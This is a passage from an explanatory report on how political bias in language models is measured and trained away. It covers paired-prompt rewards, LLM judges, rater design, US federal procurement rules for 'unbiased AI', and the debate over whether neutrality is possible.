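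Some of the pairs are also poor matches. The list pairs drag shows with beauty pageants, systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. A difference between two such answers may reflect a real difference between the subjects, and training a model to remove it could make the model less accurate.

### Training a model to be consistent

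Phan and colleagues also used this approach for training. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad a political position was, and an LLM judge rewarded direct, helpful answers. The other half were requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]." For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers, one slanted subtly to the left and one subtly to the right, and the judge placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them.

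The reward for an answer in the second half was the product of two numbers:

reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer scored 4 for balance at the midpoint of the scale, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. It scored 3 for helpfulness if it was substantial, 1 if it was evasive and 0 if it was broken. The two scores were multiplied, so a substantial, balanced answer earned 12, a substantial answer with a slight lean earned 6, and a balanced but evasive answer earned 4. The model therefore gained more from leaning slightly than from being evasive.

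Training raised the sentiment score from 20.9% to 61.5% and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% on sentiment and 87.6% on helpfulness. Training also raised the model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. The prompts in that test are quite different, so the model had learned more than the wording of its training prompts.

These gains show that the model learned to satisfy LLM judges, but nobody has shown that people would find its answers more balanced. No human raters scored the results or checked the left and right reference answers. An LLM judge found that the two references differed clearly in 97.6% of pairs, but two answers can differ without being equally far from a fair one. If Gemini wrote mild left-wing references and strong right-wing ones, the midpoint would lean right, and training would teach the model to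 treat that lean as balance.

Phan and colleagues' own model came first under all four LLM judges, but the order of the other models depended on the judge, contrary to their claim that the ranking stays the same. GPT-5.5 had the highest average of the six other leading models when it was the judge, but came fourth when the judge was Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek. The top four were never more than four percentage points apart, so changing the judge was enough to reorder them. Developers should not use a model, or a close relative of it, to judge that model's answers.

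The study also conflicts with PARETO over what a good answer is. Phan and colleagues treat presenting both sides without a resolution as a form of evasion, but the answer that did best in PARETO does this. The two can be reconciled when the request is clear. Someone who asks for an argument wants one, while someone who asks whether a policy is wise may want both sides. "Tell me how bad gun control is" could mean either, so the developer has to choose a rule before scoring the answer.

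### One pair of answers in all four tests

Suppose a model receives one request to argue that the army should guard the border and another to argue that it should not. The case for the army is two paragraphs long, attributes every argument to "supporters" and ends with a warning from critics. The case against is four paragraphs long, states its arguments as fact and repeats the false claim that federal law bars soldiers from the border. Neither answer mentions that presidents of both parties have sent troops there.

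| Fault | Perceived slant | Approval from both sides | Written rules | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one answer hedges | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| False claim about the law | No | Only if raters know the law | Only if the scorer checks facts | Only if the judge knows the law |
| Both answers leave out earlier deployments | No | No | Only if the scorer has a list of facts | No |

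Lay raters would say that one answer favours Republicans and the other favours Democrats. These ratings would mostly cancel out when averaged, perhaps leaving a small Democratic lean because the case for deploying the army is weakly argued. In an approval test, opponents of the deployment would probably like their answer more than supporters would like theirs. The scores would show that gap but not its cause, and opponents who believed the false claim might approve of their answer even more because of it.

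Both answers could pass under rules like OpenAI's, because the user asked for each to cover one side. Only the paired comparison would reliably catch the uneven hedging. If the developer fixed that by adding the same hedges to the second answer, the pair could get a perfect score even though the false claim remained. The comparison would also miss the omitted fact, because both answers leave it out.

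### Dividing the work among raters

Since no single group of raters can catch all these faults, a developer should give each group the part of the job it can do. Specialists first check claims against documents and look for missing facts, using the same kind of list they can write for training. An answer that fails this check should not go on to an approval test, where a popular error could raise its score.

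Trained coders then compare the wording of paired answers. They need a codebook, such as an adapted version of the seven categories, and they should mark the words that justify each verdict. The developer can have two coders work separately on the same pairs to see which categories are too vague to use.

Lay raters judge whether people on each side can accept the answer. The developer should group these raters by their position on the issue, as Stray and colleagues did, because most participants in that study took liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others. The developer must also choose how much each group should count, the same choice it faces when combining labels for training.

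Measuring approval of a single answer precisely is expensive. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a developer needs about 280 raters on each side to measure the gap between the sides to within 0.05. At PARETO's rates of pay, this would cost $315 to $420 per answer, before fees. PARETO had about nine raters per side for each answer. It is more practical to collect a few ratings for each of many answers and report averages by issue.

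An LLM judge can rate answers in bulk once it has passed a separate check against each group. It should match the specialists on facts, the coders on wording and each side's lay raters on approval. A single overall figure could hide the fact that a judge agrees with liberals but fails to predict what conservatives think. The developer should also check whether the judge's errors favour one side. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had language models sort news articles by slant. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. Sorting news is a different task from comparing a chatbot's answers, but a judge with this weakness would make a neutral model look left-wing and miss a far-right slant.

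### What the US government requires

Political evaluations now affect sales as well as reputations. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

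*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with both principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as those using prompt pairs on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

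Agencies have since turned this into contract terms. In May, guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) applied the memo to the department's own purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's buying, drafted a standard clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft kept both principles but dropped an earlier reference to diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. It also required the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix any problem before ending a contract. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that large technology companies still objected to the section on unbiased AI.

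GSA issued the clause on October 1, before the formal rulemaking and after accepting some of the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The memo sets no pass mark and does not say who should rate the answers, so a vendor can choose a test that makes its model look good. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% on Anthropic's test and 39.3% for sentiment on the test by Phan and colleagues. Both tests measure political balance with paired prompts, the method the memo suggests. An agency should therefore ask for the prompts, the rules and the identity of the judge along with the score. The neutrality principle also depends partly on what a developer intended, and the four designs can show that a model's answers are slanted but not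 whether anyone slanted them on purpose.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model could fully meet such a requirement. They say every answer on a political topic takes some position, because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Even a moderate position midway between left and right is political. Silence isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. Nor can anyone fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. They add that the training data and the raters have biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

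"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describes eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or take a side and say so. Across many answers, it can treat all users and topics alike, adapt to each user's own views, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth is a market in which models with different leanings compete.

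Stray and colleagues accept that every answer takes some view. They argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, and that surveys can measure whether an answer does this. But someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. Requiring equal approval from each side gives a small group as much influence as a large one, and a fringe group could demand the same treatment. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, but people can then dispute how many is enough.

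Fisher and colleagues themselves mention another reply, that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. A model that was neutral in this sense would not justify political principles by claiming that one way of life is better than another. Aldahoul and colleagues would rather drop the term "neutrality". They think bias can't be measured as a distance from neutrality when neutrality has no clear definition, so they compare models' stated positions with those of legislators, judges and voters.

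The impossibility argument refutes claims of perfect neutrality, but a developer can still show that one answer is more slanted than another. A reader can see that the model hedged the case for the army and not the case against it without needing a perfectly neutral standard. The argument is a stronger objection to methods that treat a midpoint as the right answer, including the training reward that Phan and colleagues used.

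The four designs can rank the same models differently because each rewards a different approximation of neutrality. A refusal can do well on perceived slant, an answer that presents both sides does well on approval, and treating opposing requests alike does well on paired prompts. A developer that calls its model neutral should therefore say which approximation it chose and publish the results by issue, so that people who would have chosen another can see what the developer gave up.
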